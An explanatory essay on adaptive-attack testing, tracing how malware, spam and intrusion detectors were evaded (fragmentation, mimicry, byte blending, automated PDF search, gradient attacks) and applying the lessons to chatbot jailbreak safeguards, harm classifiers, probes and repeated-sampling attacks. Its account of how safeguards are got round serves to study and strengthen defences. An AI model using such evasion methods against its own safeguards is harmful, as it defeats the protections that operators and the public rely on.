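# Adaptive-attack testing of security detectors, and what it teaches about testing AI safeguards against jailbreaks

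## Detectors, AI safeguards and attackers who respond

Adaptive-attack testing evaluates a security measure against an attacker who studies it and changes the attack in response. It comes from computer security, where researchers build detectors, which are programs that label a file, network connection or message as malicious or benign. People who write malicious software (malware) have good reason to find out how the labelling works. This testing now also matters to companies that run AI chatbots, because some users try to get past the companies' safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse.

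A tester can instead use fixed attacks, such as a collection of last year's malware, which are chosen without regard to the defence under test and left unchanged during the test. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted in response to the particular defence. Fixed attacks take few resources to run and let researchers compare two defences on identical inputs, but real attackers can adapt to the defence they face.

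### How a learned detector works

Older antivirus programs searched files for signatures, patterns that analysts had extracted from known malware. In their survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) note that signatures are tedious to extract and that attackers can evade them, for instance by encrypting or repacking a file. A learned detector instead uses a statistical model fitted to labelled examples, in the hope that it will also catch new malware. Learned detectors for Windows programs go back at least to 2001, according to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection.

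The detector first turns a file into a list of numbers, called features. Drebin, a detector for Android apps that Li and colleagues use as an example, records a 1 or a 0 for each of many properties, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages or whether its code calls the function that returns the phone's identity number. These are static features, which a program can extract without running the file. Dynamic features come from watching the file run, which takes time and an elaborate isolated environment, as *Trident* explains. However, attackers can alter static features more easily.

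Next the model combines the features into a score. Drebin uses about the simplest method there is, a weighted sum. If x₁ to x_d are the features of a file and w₁ to w_d are the weights, the score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where b is a constant. Training sets the weights: an algorithm works through many files with known labels and adjusts the weights until the average error on those files is as small as it can make it. Other detectors use decision trees or neural networks in place of the sum, but they too produce a score. The detector then compares the score with a threshold, τ, and flags the file if s ≥ τ.

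An intrusion detector has the same parts but takes network traffic as its input. Its features include how long a connection lasted, how many bytes went each way, and how many failed logins came before it. In newer systems, a neural network often derives the features from the traffic on its own. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes this development across several branches of security.

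A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input can only raise both rates. A true-positive rate therefore means little by itself, since a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a large public benchmark for malware detectors, therefore reports the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that may be too high in practice, because when attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections.

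The same benchmark is a careful example of a fixed test. Joyce and colleagues collected files over 64 weeks and used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, so that a detector is tested on files newer than any it learned from. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products had flagged at first. This "challenge" set is harder than the ordinary one, but it is still fixed, because nobody has reworked its files to get past the detector under test.

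### The layers around a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. The companies that offer the most capable models do not rely on any single safeguard to stop misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a post about its model Claude Fable 5, calls a combination of imperfect measures "defense in depth". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists much the same combination: refusals learned in training, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection and disruption of misuse.

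Refusal training teaches the language model itself to decline harmful requests. Unlike a malware detector, it has no separate score and no threshold that an engineer can adjust. The decision appears only in what the model writes. Refusals can still vary by user. According to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained that model so that its refusals can become more cautious and cover more subjects for users flagged as potentially high risk.

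Harm classifiers, which flag harmful requests or answers, are much closer to malware detectors. A harm classifier is either a model separate from the chatbot or a probe on the chatbot's internal activity. An input classifier scores the user's message, and an output classifier scores the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a third type from Anthropic, the exchange classifier. It scores the reply together with the message that prompted it, because a reply can look harmless by itself but harmful next to the question. It processes the reply in batches while the chatbot is still writing, so the system can cut an answer off partway.

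A probe makes use of numbers that the chatbot computes anyway. As a language model produces each token, its layers generate long lists of intermediate values called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a stands for the activations, w for the probe's weights, and σ for the squeezing function. This is Drebin's sum with different features. An engineer chose Drebin's features, whereas the probe's come out of the language model's own training. Since the activations already exist, the probe costs almost nothing to run.

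Because a probe takes little compute, screening in two stages is attractive. In the deployed system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores every exchange, and only those above a first threshold go to a larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The first threshold can be low because crossing it triggers a second check rather than a refusal. In several of their experiments, the researchers set a classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. Malware researchers similarly fix the false-positive rate first and then measure how much the detector catches.

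After a flag, the system may stop the answer or pass the request to a weaker model, depending on policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the second approach. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. It expected many false positives and accepted them because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The last layer, account enforcement, deals with users rather than single messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and countermeasures from the US standards agency NIST, includes logging user activity, banning people whose intentions appear malicious, checking identities and limiting the number of queries. A test that replays stored prompts leaves this layer out, since nobody's account is at stake. The layer also depends on the company running the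 model itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training), anyone who downloads them can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate classifiers, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

### What attackers want, know and can do

A security test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. A detector may stop an attacker with ten tries but fail against one with a million, so a result without a threat model is hard to interpret.

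What an attacker knows depends largely on access. White-box attackers can see the defence's internals, including its weights. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and observe the responses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) divide the black-box case further, because an attacker who sees the model's numerical scores learns more from each attempt than one who sees only the finished text. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows which features a detector uses but not how it weighs them.

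An attacker's level of access is separate from whether the attacker adapts. The NIST catalogue classes adaptive attacks as white-box because they take explicit account of the defence. But a black-box attacker can also adapt, by sending something, seeing it blocked, changing it and sending it again. Much of the testing of AI safeguards works this way. This is called red-teaming, where people or programs play the attacker with the owner's consent.

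The two fields also differ in what an attacker can change. Malware has to keep working after it is modified. Li and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which must declare the permissions it uses. If an attacker deletes a declaration to make the app look less suspicious, the app fails when it runs. Someone attacking a chatbot can reword a request almost without limit, provided the model can still interpret it and the answer is still useful.

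A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request. Definitions differ on how widely it must work. AISI uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model, while Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the target questions in one subject area. Neither definition requires the jailbreak to work on other companies' models.

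In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Terminology varies. The NIST catalogue calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also has a "direct" kind, in which the user supplies the instructions.

Testers usually summarize results with the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack achieves its goal. The rate can change a great deal depending on whether they count attempts or requests. If they make ten attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and 25 of the 500 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the attack success rate is 5% by attempt and 50% by request. With a chatbot, a person or model, called the judge, must also decide whether each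 answer was harmful enough to count. A lenient judge and a strict one can produce different rates for the same answers.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's malware detector scores files by adding up points. A file gets six points if it carries the trace of a certain packing tool (a program that compresses other programs), six if it contains a web address known for spreading malware, and at most four for minor oddities. The detector blocks any file with six points or more.

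The company runs the detector on 100 stored malicious files from last year. Ninety-eight carry the packing trace, and the detector blocks them all. It misses the other two, which have neither the trace nor a known address. The company reports a true-positive rate of 98%.

Then an attacker finds out about the packing trace. A white-box attacker could read it off the list of points, while a black-box attacker could submit one program in two different packings and see that only one gets blocked. The attacker repacks all the malicious files with another tool. The files do the same harm as before, but 98 of them lose six points. Eleven of those also contain a known address, so the detector still blocks them. The other 87 get through, along with the two it already missed, and the attack success rate rises from 2% to 89%. The false-positive rate stays the same because the attacker hasn't changed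 any benign files, so customers' complaints about false alarms won't show the company that anything has changed.

The 98% correctly measured the share of these 100 files, as the company had stored them, that reached the threshold. If the company had picked them at random from all the malware it encountered last year, the figure would also be a fair estimate for the rest of that malware, and it would remain useful as long as attackers kept using the same packing tool. But it did not measure how hard it is to change a blocked file so that it gets through. Testing more stored files would not have helped, because a detector that blocked 9,800 out of 10,000 would have been just as easy to defeat if it had relied on the same trace to detect nearly all of them.

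The second result, 11 blocked out of 100, also needs careful reading because it comes from one attacker, who knew one fact and made one change. A more thorough attacker would have replaced the web addresses too, while one who could neither see inside the detector nor test files against it might never have discovered the trace. The company can add the new tool's trace to its list, and the attacker can then look for a third tool. Testers want to know how the detector performs against the strongest attacker the threat model allows, but one failed attack doesn't show that others would fail.

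Fixed tests may mislead the people who test AI safeguards as they misled security researchers, and the same remedy may work. Nasr and colleagues regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as further instances of a problem that the field has studied for a decade, and they think research on language models largely overlooked the lesson. The comparison is not exact. A company that runs a chatbot can watch an attacker's attempts as they come in and close the account, which the maker of a detector installed on somebody else's computer often cannot do. A fixed test could therefore make a safeguard look weaker than it is. On the other hand, rephrasing a question takes no programming skill, so many more people can adapt an attack, and a fixed test could overstate a safeguard's strength even more than it did the detectors'.

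## What theory says about an attacker who moves second

The invented malware detector missed 2% of the stored files, then 89% of the same files after the attacker had repacked them. These figures estimate two different quantities. Let x₁, …, x_n be n malicious inputs, such as the 100 stored files, and let m(x) be 1 if the detector misses the input x and 0 if it flags it. A fixed test estimates the plain average:

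F_fixed = (1/n) · [m(x₁) + m(x₂) + … + m(x_n)].

Now let A(x) be the set of allowed versions of x, meaning everything the attacker could send in place of x that would still do the same malicious job. An attacker who knows the detector looks through A(x) for a version that gets past it. The failure rate against that attacker is

F_worst = (1/n) · [M(x₁) + M(x₂) + … + M(x_n)],

where M(x) is the largest value of m(x′) for any x′ in A(x). M(x) is therefore 1 if even one allowed version gets through, and 0 only if the detector flags them all. The attacker can normally send x unchanged, so x itself belongs to A(x), and the largest value over the set can't be smaller than the value at x. That holds for every input, so F_worst ≥ F_fixed. The inequality can fail only if the stored attacks include some that the threat model rules out, for instance attacks that somebody built with white-box access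 when the threat model is black-box.

Testers can rarely compute F_worst, because A(x) is usually too large to search. Instead, they run some attack and count its successes, which can underestimate F_worst but can't overestimate it. The 89% came from repacking alone. If the attacker may also replace the web addresses, no file keeps more than four points, and F_worst is 100%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a sign of such an underestimate, called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to hold up better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. The more powerful attacker could have copied the weaker one, so the test must have been incomplete.

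In actual use, some attackers adapt and others don't, so neither quantity is the actual failure rate. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, argues there that it is usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. One hardened image classifier beat the undefended model only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

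### Games between a spam filter and a spammer

If the attacker moves first and commits to a procedure that doesn't depend on the detector, Gilmer and colleagues point out that the procedure produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker moves second and uses the detector's own weights to build the attack, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn, because every change to the detector also changes the attacks.

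*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game with costs and payoffs. Its simple statistical filter adds up the evidence from each word, much as Drebin adds up the properties of an app. The spammer can change an email x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′) and gains G if an email that would have been blocked gets through. The spammer's best reply to a known filter is to find the lowest-cost x′ that the filter passes, and to send it if W(x, x′) < G. In effect, A(x) contains only the versions that cost the spammer less than G.

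They tried this on a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. Adding a word cost the spammer one unit, and a delivered email earned 20 units. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails before the spammer adapted, and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, built to anticipate the spammer's best reply, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. But that result relied on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer kept planning against the original filter, so the defender was now moving second.

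When the researchers let both sides keep responding, the word-adding game never settled. The spammer padded emails with the words that looked most innocent, and the retrained filter learned to associate those words with spam. The spammer then dropped them, so they looked innocent again by the next retraining. The filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, put the defender first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. Here the leader chooses the filter's weights, w, and the follower then alters the emails to suit. The leader has to reason backwards. If R(w) is the set of replies that would be best for the follower, and L(w, r) is the leader's cost when the follower makes reply r, the leader chooses the w that minimizes

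the largest value of L(w, r) for any r in R(w).

This differs from assuming that the follower wants to do as much damage as possible. A spammer wants sales, and some of the emails that would hurt the provider most may not sell anything. Brückner and Scheffer also considered a game in which both sides choose at the same time, but its guarantees fail if the spammer can probe the filter before writing an email.

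In tests on four email collections, two of their three defender-first filters generally did better than ordinary filters that ignored the attacker, although most methods performed similarly on a collection that covered only three months. The best defender-first filter had 16 significant wins and 14 losses against the simultaneous-move model. The test emails were already stored, and the people who wrote them had never seen these filters. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the filters handle changes in spam over time than of how they handle a follower who has studied them.

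*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) extends the defender-first game to conversations with a language model, which have many moves rather than two. Each reply from the model changes what the user can try next, so a reply that steers the user away from a dangerous subject may avoid harm at that point but still make a later jailbreak possible.

### What the attacker knows, and the price of finding out

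The usual reason for assuming that the attacker knows the design comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys and everything else should count as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Any secret may leak, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

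A learned detector fits this principle awkwardly because it has no key. Its weights are the nearest equivalent, but replacing them means retraining, and a detector retrained on the same data may well make the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless apply the principle to defences for language models. They also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they are testing whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. They would not call a defence truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours. Assuming such a strong attacker seems right for judging a design, but it is pessimistic as a forecast of what most attackers will do, since companies seldom publish the details of their filters.

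Without those details, an attacker has to experiment. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries the attacker needs. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker can then send any other messages, but learns only whether each gets through. The aim is to find the message that departs least from the one the attacker would ideally send, while still passing the filter.

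For filters that use a weighted sum, Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. If the features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, the attacker can get within twice the lowest cost. In the yes-or-no case, the attacker starts from the message that passes, repeatedly tries undoing one change or replacing two changes with one, and keeps each result that still passes. This doesn't require working out the weights. Other classifiers can be harder to explore: if a filter passes only two messages and the attacker knows one, finding the other could take an exponential number of queries.

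Lowd and Meek then trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000 across combinations. In more than half of the runs, the cost was within 17% of the lowest possible. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker found no feature that changed the filter's verdict (16% for one filter and 28% for the other). The algorithm was designed to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries, so a practised spammer might need far fewer.

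Hiding the filter's weights therefore didn't prevent evasion, but it forced the attacker to send thousands of messages, which a watchful defender might notice. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can set the features directly. A chatbot user chooses words, and the activations that a linear probe reads depend on those words in complicated ways, so the theorem doesn't apply to probes, even though they also use a weighted sum.

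### Is it easier just to notice the tampering?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, ignoring the computation required, detecting and rejecting an altered input is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly. Many researchers had expected it to be easier. The proof concerns image classifiers and attackers who can change an image x by at most some distance. A program g that either labels an image or rejects it is called robust at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x.

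Tramèr uses g to construct a classifier h that doesn't need to reject anything. Suppose h receives an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x.

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a label, output that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g does not reject, and output its label.

A label from step 1 is correct because x̂ is well within ε of x. The search in step 2 must find an image, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and g doesn't reject x. The search might find a different image, x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, x′ is then within ε of x, so g's label for it is correct too. A program that can reject tampered images at distance ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

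The search in step 2 is computationally intractable if g is a neural network, so nobody could use h in practice, and the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient and robust g. The theorem casts doubt on claims about g only if unlimited computing power at the moment of use would not by itself make robust classification much easier. Tramèr has evidence for this premise but no proof. Existing robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of training data than by computing power, and h needs no more training data than g.

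Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published defences, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper reported 75% accuracy against changes up to a distance of 2.9, which implied that an ordinary classifier could reach 75% at 1.45. The best classifier then known reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the developers had tested their defences only against fixed attacks and had mistaken F_fixed for F_worst.

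A harm classifier does a similar task to g, since it can block an answer without having to write a better one. But the proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure of size for a patch stuck onto an image does not. For harm classifiers, the theorem is at most a reason to be suspicious when one seems to succeed easily.

### Repeated tries

An attacker may also succeed by persistence. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

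1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. After 300 tries, that chance is about 95%, since the chance that every try has failed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Tries against a real classifier are rarely independent. A malware detector normally gives the same file the same score every time, so sending one blocked file 300 times produces 300 blocks. Slightly altered copies also tend to be blocked if they share the feature that triggered the flag. The formula overstates the danger in these cases, but understates it when the attacker learns from each block, because p then rises as the attack goes on. A company may also ban the account long before the 300th try.

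Chatbots come closer to the formula, because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model, without any jailbreak. A judge model rated how specific and convincing the answers were. It counted no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers to each identically worded request, it counted successes on half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since rating more answers per request gives it more chances to count a success wrongly.

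Even if the tries are independent, putting an average success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer when some requests are harder than others. Suppose that half of the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 95% of the requests after 300 tries, but the attacker succeeds on only about 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder form of this in data on 159 harmful requests to several AI models. For each request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. But if S(k) is the average success rate after k tries, −log S(k) fell only as a power of k for most of the models, because a few very resistant requests held the average down. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, for which every request succeeded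 within the allotted tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law. The exact curve matters for predicting the result of 10,000 tries from a test with 100.

### Which inputs may the attacker send?

F_worst has no definite value until someone specifies A(x), and Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers studying image classifiers had mostly specified it badly. They sort attackers by what each attacker is free to submit, and look for a realistic example of each type.

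| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could notice | No compelling case found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not make a person suspicious | Innocent-sounding audio that gives commands to a home voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
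| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Well over fifty papers had instead assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only by a small mathematical distance. This assumption comes closest to the first row, which has no realistic case, but it fits even that row poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change by these measures. The set of allowed changes can also decide the result. One classifier of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it within its distance limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels and left the digits legible, its robustness was 0%.

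Real malware authors can write whatever they like as long as the program works. They don't start from a random file and make as few changes as possible. Jailbreaks belong in the same row of the table, since the user can write any message that gets the model to provide useful harmful help. But researchers have not agreed on how to define that set of messages. The distance between two texts is a poor guide, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating it changes every word and keeps the meaning. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can also cause large and unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour.

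Malware has no natural distance either, but a researcher can run a changed file to see whether it still belongs in A(x). With a jailbreak, the answer depends on what the model writes back and whether a judge considers it harmful enough, and judges disagree. A user can also spread one request over several messages, so it is unclear what counts as a single input x.

Testers can still establish a lower bound on F_worst by producing messages that everyone accepts as jailbreaks. But they can't get an upper bound from failed attacks, because nobody can list all the messages that the attacks would have had to cover.

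## Laboratory attacks on intrusion and malware detectors

The first recorded laboratory attacks on detectors date from 1998, six years before Dalvi and colleagues published their spam-filter game. The first detectors attacked didn't learn from data, but they failed in much the same way as the hypothetical detector that relied on a packing trace.

### Intrusion detectors

Most commercial intrusion detectors of the 1990s copied the traffic on a network and searched it for signatures of known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular products with one well-known attack on web servers. All four raised an alarm when the researchers sent the attack normally. The researchers then sent it in fragments, which the receiving computer puts back together. The products missed it in every fragmentation test that the researchers could run, seven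 for three of the products and six for the fourth.

The researchers needed only black-box access. They sent traffic, watched the alarm console and compared the alarms with what the target computer had received. An intrusion monitor has to predict how the target will interpret traffic, and an attacker can exploit any difference between the two interpretations. A harm classifier separate from the chatbot could have the same problem if it interprets a message differently than the chatbot does.

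The tests don't rank the products. One was an engine for building detectors rather than a finished detector, and Ptacek and Newsham could reach another only over the internet, at an organization that already used it. But some of the flaws were so basic that the researchers suspected the vendors had done no in-depth testing. They also pointed out that an attacker could cause false alarms on purpose. Many of the products could respond to an attack by blocking the sender's address, so an attacker could forge an attack from an important server and get the detector to block that server.

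Anomaly detectors seemed promising because they record normal behaviour and flag departures from it instead of searching for known attacks. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied one called pH, which monitors a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system). During training, pH records which sequences of six calls occur. Afterwards it counts the sequences that don't match its records and slows the program down as mismatches accumulate. Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server for two days and confirmed that it caught an off-the-shelf attack script. They assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and most or all of the recorded sequences, and could take control of the server program without making any system calls.

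Testers can rarely search the whole set A(x) of allowed versions of an attack, but pH was simple enough for Wagner and Soto to do it. They described the set of call sequences that pH accepts without a mismatch and the set that an attacker can produce by padding the attack with calls that have no effect. A program could check in under a second whether the two sets overlapped. At first they did not overlap, which proved that such padding could not hide this attack completely.

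The researchers then identified the steps that had prevented a match and replaced them with others that would serve an intruder about as well. For the revised attack, the program found a disguised sequence of more than 130 calls that produced no mismatches. The search took a few hours. The earlier proof was correct, but it covered too few sequences of calls, because an intruder wants control of the machine and doesn't care which calls achieve it.

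Wagner and Soto acknowledged that they tested only one script against one program on one operating system, and that they checked the disguised sequence against the recorded data instead of running it on a protected machine. They said the experiment showed that a risk existed but not how large it was.

Four years later, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) described a similar attack on PAYL, a detector that looks for unusual network packets. PAYL learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length, and a second version also does this for each pair of bytes. Attackers already had tools that defeat signatures by giving every copy of an attack a different appearance, but these tools don't make the copies look normal. The researchers trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, more than four million packets, and found thresholds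 at which it flagged every attack produced by the most effective of these tools.

They then disguised the attack so that its byte frequencies matched those of normal traffic. The attacker knew PAYL's learning algorithm but not its exact threshold, and could observe some normal traffic to the target. Only 8 to 40 packets were needed to estimate what PAYL would classify as normal. The disguised attacks scored far below the thresholds that had caught all the earlier ones.

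A stricter threshold would not have helped much. If PAYL flagged 0.1% of normal packets, the whole attack fitted into one packet of the longest size tested. If it flagged 10%, which would produce too many false alarms for an operator to handle, the attacker needed two or three such packets. With the shortest packets, the attacker needed more packets, as many as 17 in one case, and one of the two methods of disguise sometimes failed.

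Fogla and colleagues suggested giving PAYL a secret setting, like a cipher's key. During training, PAYL could pick a gap at random and count pairs of bytes separated by that gap, so an attacker who knew the algorithm would still have to guess the gap. They had only preliminary results. They also noted that slower detectors, which analyse what the code in a packet would do, might catch the disguised attacks that PAYL missed.

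### PDF malware

A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and malicious PDFs tend to have different trees from ordinary documents. PDFrate uses these differences to detect malicious files with 1,000 decision trees. Its score is the share of decision trees that classify a file as malicious, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Hidost, a later detector, records whether each of 6,087 particular paths occurs in the file's object tree. Its developers designed it to resist evasion.

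Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, sorted attackers by how much they know about a deployed detector and simulated several kinds of attacker against PDFrate. Its accuracy fell substantially even under simple attacks. A defence that PDFrate's developers had proposed worked only when the attack exactly matched the one they had anticipated.

Hidost's developers had tried to attack their own detector. It missed 28 of 5,000 malicious files before the attack and 30 afterwards, and they called this the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) showed that a far stronger attack was possible. It replaced the human attacker with an automated search, which made random changes to a malicious PDF and kept the most promising versions for further changes. The search opened each version in a sandbox, an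 isolated machine on which files can run safely, to check that it still caused harm. The search had access to the detector's score for each version but not to the detector's internals. It could submit an unlimited number of versions, and the detector never changed in response.

For each of the 500 starting files, the search found a working version that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded Hidost. On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFrate (an average of 16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost (5 minutes per file). Running files in the sandbox took most of that time. Of the 2,859 versions that evaded Hidost, 761 only added material to the file, a kind of attack that Hidost's developers had claimed it would resist.

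Xu and colleagues also examined why the attacks worked. One file's PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after the search added some ordinary pages. The most important change was to the number of fonts. Malware authors had seldom put text in their files, so during training the absence of fonts had become evidence of malice. But they can add fonts without changing what the malware does. More training data of the same kind would not have removed this weakness.

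An attacker may not need access to the detector they want to evade. For 388 of the 500 files, versions that the search had developed against Hidost also evaded PDFrate. Versions developed against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two files, because their changes barely affected the paths that Hidost checks. Hiding the numerical scores wouldn't have protected either detector, since a later search that used verdicts instead of scores also evaded both on all 500 files.

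The researchers selected the 500 files from 10,980 malicious PDFs in a public archive, keeping those that worked in their sandbox, survived some technical processing and set off both detectors. The first two conditions left 1,384 files, of which PDFrate flagged 1,378 but Hidost only 502. Switching to a different set of archived files had therefore lowered Hidost's true-positive rate from above 99% to 36% before anyone tried to evade it. The selection doesn't weaken the finding about evasion, because an attacker doesn't need to alter a file that the detector already misses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search would not have proved either detector robust.

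### Android and Windows malware

By the mid-2010s, researchers had found that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and they began trying the same mathematics on malware. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each feature would change the detector's score, and then alter the features with the most effect. In malware studies, the attacker is usually allowed only to add features to a file, because removing one could break the program.

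Kathrin Grosse and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on the features of Drebin, the Android detector described earlier. Li reports the figures from two of their studies. In one, up to 85% of the malicious apps evaded detection. In the other, the attack raised the share of malicious apps that the detector missed from 9.73% to at least 63%. The researchers also tried two defences borrowed from image recognition. In distillation, a second network learns from the first network's probabilities rather than from yes-or-no labels, which should make its scores change more smoothly. This helped only slightly in the second study. Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data, and in one configuration it reduced the share of malicious apps missed from 73% to 67%.

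Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, made a broader comparison, with twelve white-box attacks and four defences. The defences were distillation, adversarial training, an ensemble of three different networks, and random feature nullification, which ignores a random selection of features each time. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that evaded detection for some of the attacks.

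| What the attacker does | No defence | Distillation | Random nullification | Ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7 | 12.0 | 85.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Adds features chosen by gradient | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 |
| Removes features chosen by gradient | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Alternates between removing and adding | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25.5 |
| Adds features chosen by a second neural network | 77.1 | 95.8 | 100 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

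Of the defences taken from image classification, only adversarial training had much success. Distillation made some attacks more effective, and random nullification missed most malware even without an attack. The ensemble stopped one kind of attack but did not help against the gradient attacks in the table. Podschwadt and Takabi consider feature-removing attacks less realistic, because the malware's writer would have to find another way to get the same behaviour. That would make the 100% in the last column less important, but it still matters a great deal if some malware writers are willing to rewrite their code.

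In the same column, the alternating attack, which could both add and remove features, succeeded only 25.5% of the time, even though an attacker with both options could simply remove features and succeed every time. This is hardness inversion, which Gilmer and colleagues described as a sign of an incomplete test, so 25.5% understates what this attacker could do. Each percentage also rests on only about 50 malicious apps, because the dataset had 398 apps, half of them malicious, and the researchers held back a quarter for testing. On a much larger dataset, the best attack got 32.8% of malicious apps past an undefended network that missed 5.6% without any attack.

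The definition of adversarial training explains why it helps and why its protection is uneven. Ideally, it would choose the weights θ that minimize

the average, over the malicious files x, of the largest error L(θ, x′) for any x′ in A(x),

which is close to minimizing F_worst directly. (Benign files enter with their ordinary error.) But nobody can find the largest error over such a big set. In practice some attack program looks for a large one, and the weights adjust to whatever that program finds. A different attack may search parts of A(x) that the first one never reached.

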